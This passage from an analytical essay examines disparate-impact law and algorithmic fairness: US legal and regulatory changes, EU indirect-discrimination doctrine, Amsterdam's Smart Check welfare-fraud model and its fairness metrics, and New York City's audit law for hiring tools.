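Its main constitutional argument is that fear of a lawsuit pushes employers to make decisions by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The city had treated the gap as decisive, which is good evidence that people who fear an investigation can come to treat the threshold that triggers it as a standard they must meet. The software companies Raghavan and Kim describe do something similar. The case is weaker evidence against investigating disparities at all, since the Court required the city to have much better grounds before it acted.

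These changes bind federal agencies more than they bind anyone else. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Former agency leaders warned that relying on the opinion would be risky for employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its rules for hiring civil servants on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC wants to rescind the Guidelines altogether, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it had sent a proposal to the White House for review by October 2026.

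Disparities will also become harder to find. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers each year by job category, and the EEOC has used these reports to look for signs of discrimination. In July 2026 it proposed ending the requirement, arguing that it didn't need the data to enforce the law and that the burden on employers outweighed the benefit (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In December it voted 2–1 to end the requirement (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Claimants can still ask a court for an employer's records, but they need some reason to sue first.

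### The burden of proof in European law

European Union law calls the same problem indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a rule that looks neutral is unlawful if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A claimant has to establish facts, which may include statistics, from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side then has to prove that it did not discriminate.

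A European employer has to prove more than an American one, because a rule isn't "necessary" if a less harmful one would serve the same purpose. In Europe, the warehouse would have to explain why it couldn't offer a course in lifting, whereas in the United States the claimant would have to raise that alternative.

The two systems also treated opaque decisions differently. In the same year as *Wards Cove*, the European Court of Justice heard a case against the Danish company Danfoss, which paid men about 7% more on average than women in the same grades. Because the women couldn't tell which criteria had produced the difference, the court held that the company had to prove that its pay system didn't discriminate. The workers in *Wards Cove* had to identify the responsible practice themselves. Since 1991, American claimants have been able to challenge a whole decision process if they can show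 that its parts can't be separated. Under the reasoning in the Danish case, the secrecy of a hiring algorithm is a reason to demand an explanation.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2019, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, and it tried to establish whether the model was fair before using it on anyone. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and by the city's figures more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors. It gave its code and results to three news organisations, and one of them, Lighthouse Reports, published the figures in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

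The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out nationality, sex and age. For the first version, Lighthouse gives these figures:

| Statistic | Fraction | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP+FP) / everyone | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP+FP) | 40% | 33% |
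| False positive rate | FP / (FP+TN) | 26% | 44% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 14% | 18% |

The model flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were also right more often for them. The result is inconclusive under Gaebler and Goel's combined test, as it was for COMPAS.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the share of flags that are wrong because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. But the false positive share has a drawback, because it is a share of everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation. The table implies that staff judged 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to need it. If the false positive share were 14% in both groups, the model would flag 26% of the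 Dutch applicants with nothing wrong and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. Someone who thinks that equally blameless people should face equal risks would have chosen the false positive rate, which counts only applicants with nothing wrong.

Amsterdam tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's criterion, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the caseworkers' mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more.

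The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants' past cases that had needed investigation and more to those that hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the connection between nationality and suspicion in the data. It worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't checked.

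Lighthouse overstates the trade-off between criteria by describing it as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility results rule out fully meeting certain criteria at once, but not improving on two of them at the same time. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would narrow both the gap in false positives and the gap in the share flagged.

More seriously, nobody seems to have established why the first model had the disparity. Reweighting would help to correct the cause if past investigators had been too ready to find fault with migrants. But if migrants' applications really had contained more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, reweighting would mostly hide a difference that translated forms might have removed. The caseworkers' mistakes affected Dutch nationals more, so the first explanation wasn't obviously right. But the figures now met the criterion, and the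 project manager, Paul de Koning, told reporters that the team could continue "because it was fair". The city likewise states on its *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The live pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The biases returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them.

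Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. A ratio of 1.22 could mean that the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. It could also mean that the model wrongly flagged 200 of the men and 244 of the women, in which case the figure would be under 2%.

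De Koning wanted another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Stopping was reasonable, since the model also failed at its main task. But the city went back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes, by its own analysis, fell more on women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. If a disparity is a reason to investigate, that applies to caseworkers as well as models.

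Some critics thought no test result could have justified the project. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. De Zwart's warning, unlike the council's objection, is about differences between groups, and the city could have investigated it, at least for groups large enough to give reliable figures.

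### New York City's hiring-tool audits

Amsterdam published its results voluntarily. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools every year, and to post a summary online. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, for each sex, each race and each combination of the two. This is the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without explaining the ratio, so the law leaves any follow-up to applicants, journalists and other agencies.

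Courts and auditors have had little to follow up. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool was in use. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or largely determine its result, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report may therefore mean that an employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or would rather not publish the figures. The published reports probably give too favourable a picture, since an employer whose tool shows a large disparity has the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply.

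The city agency that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, and received two in the first two years. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.
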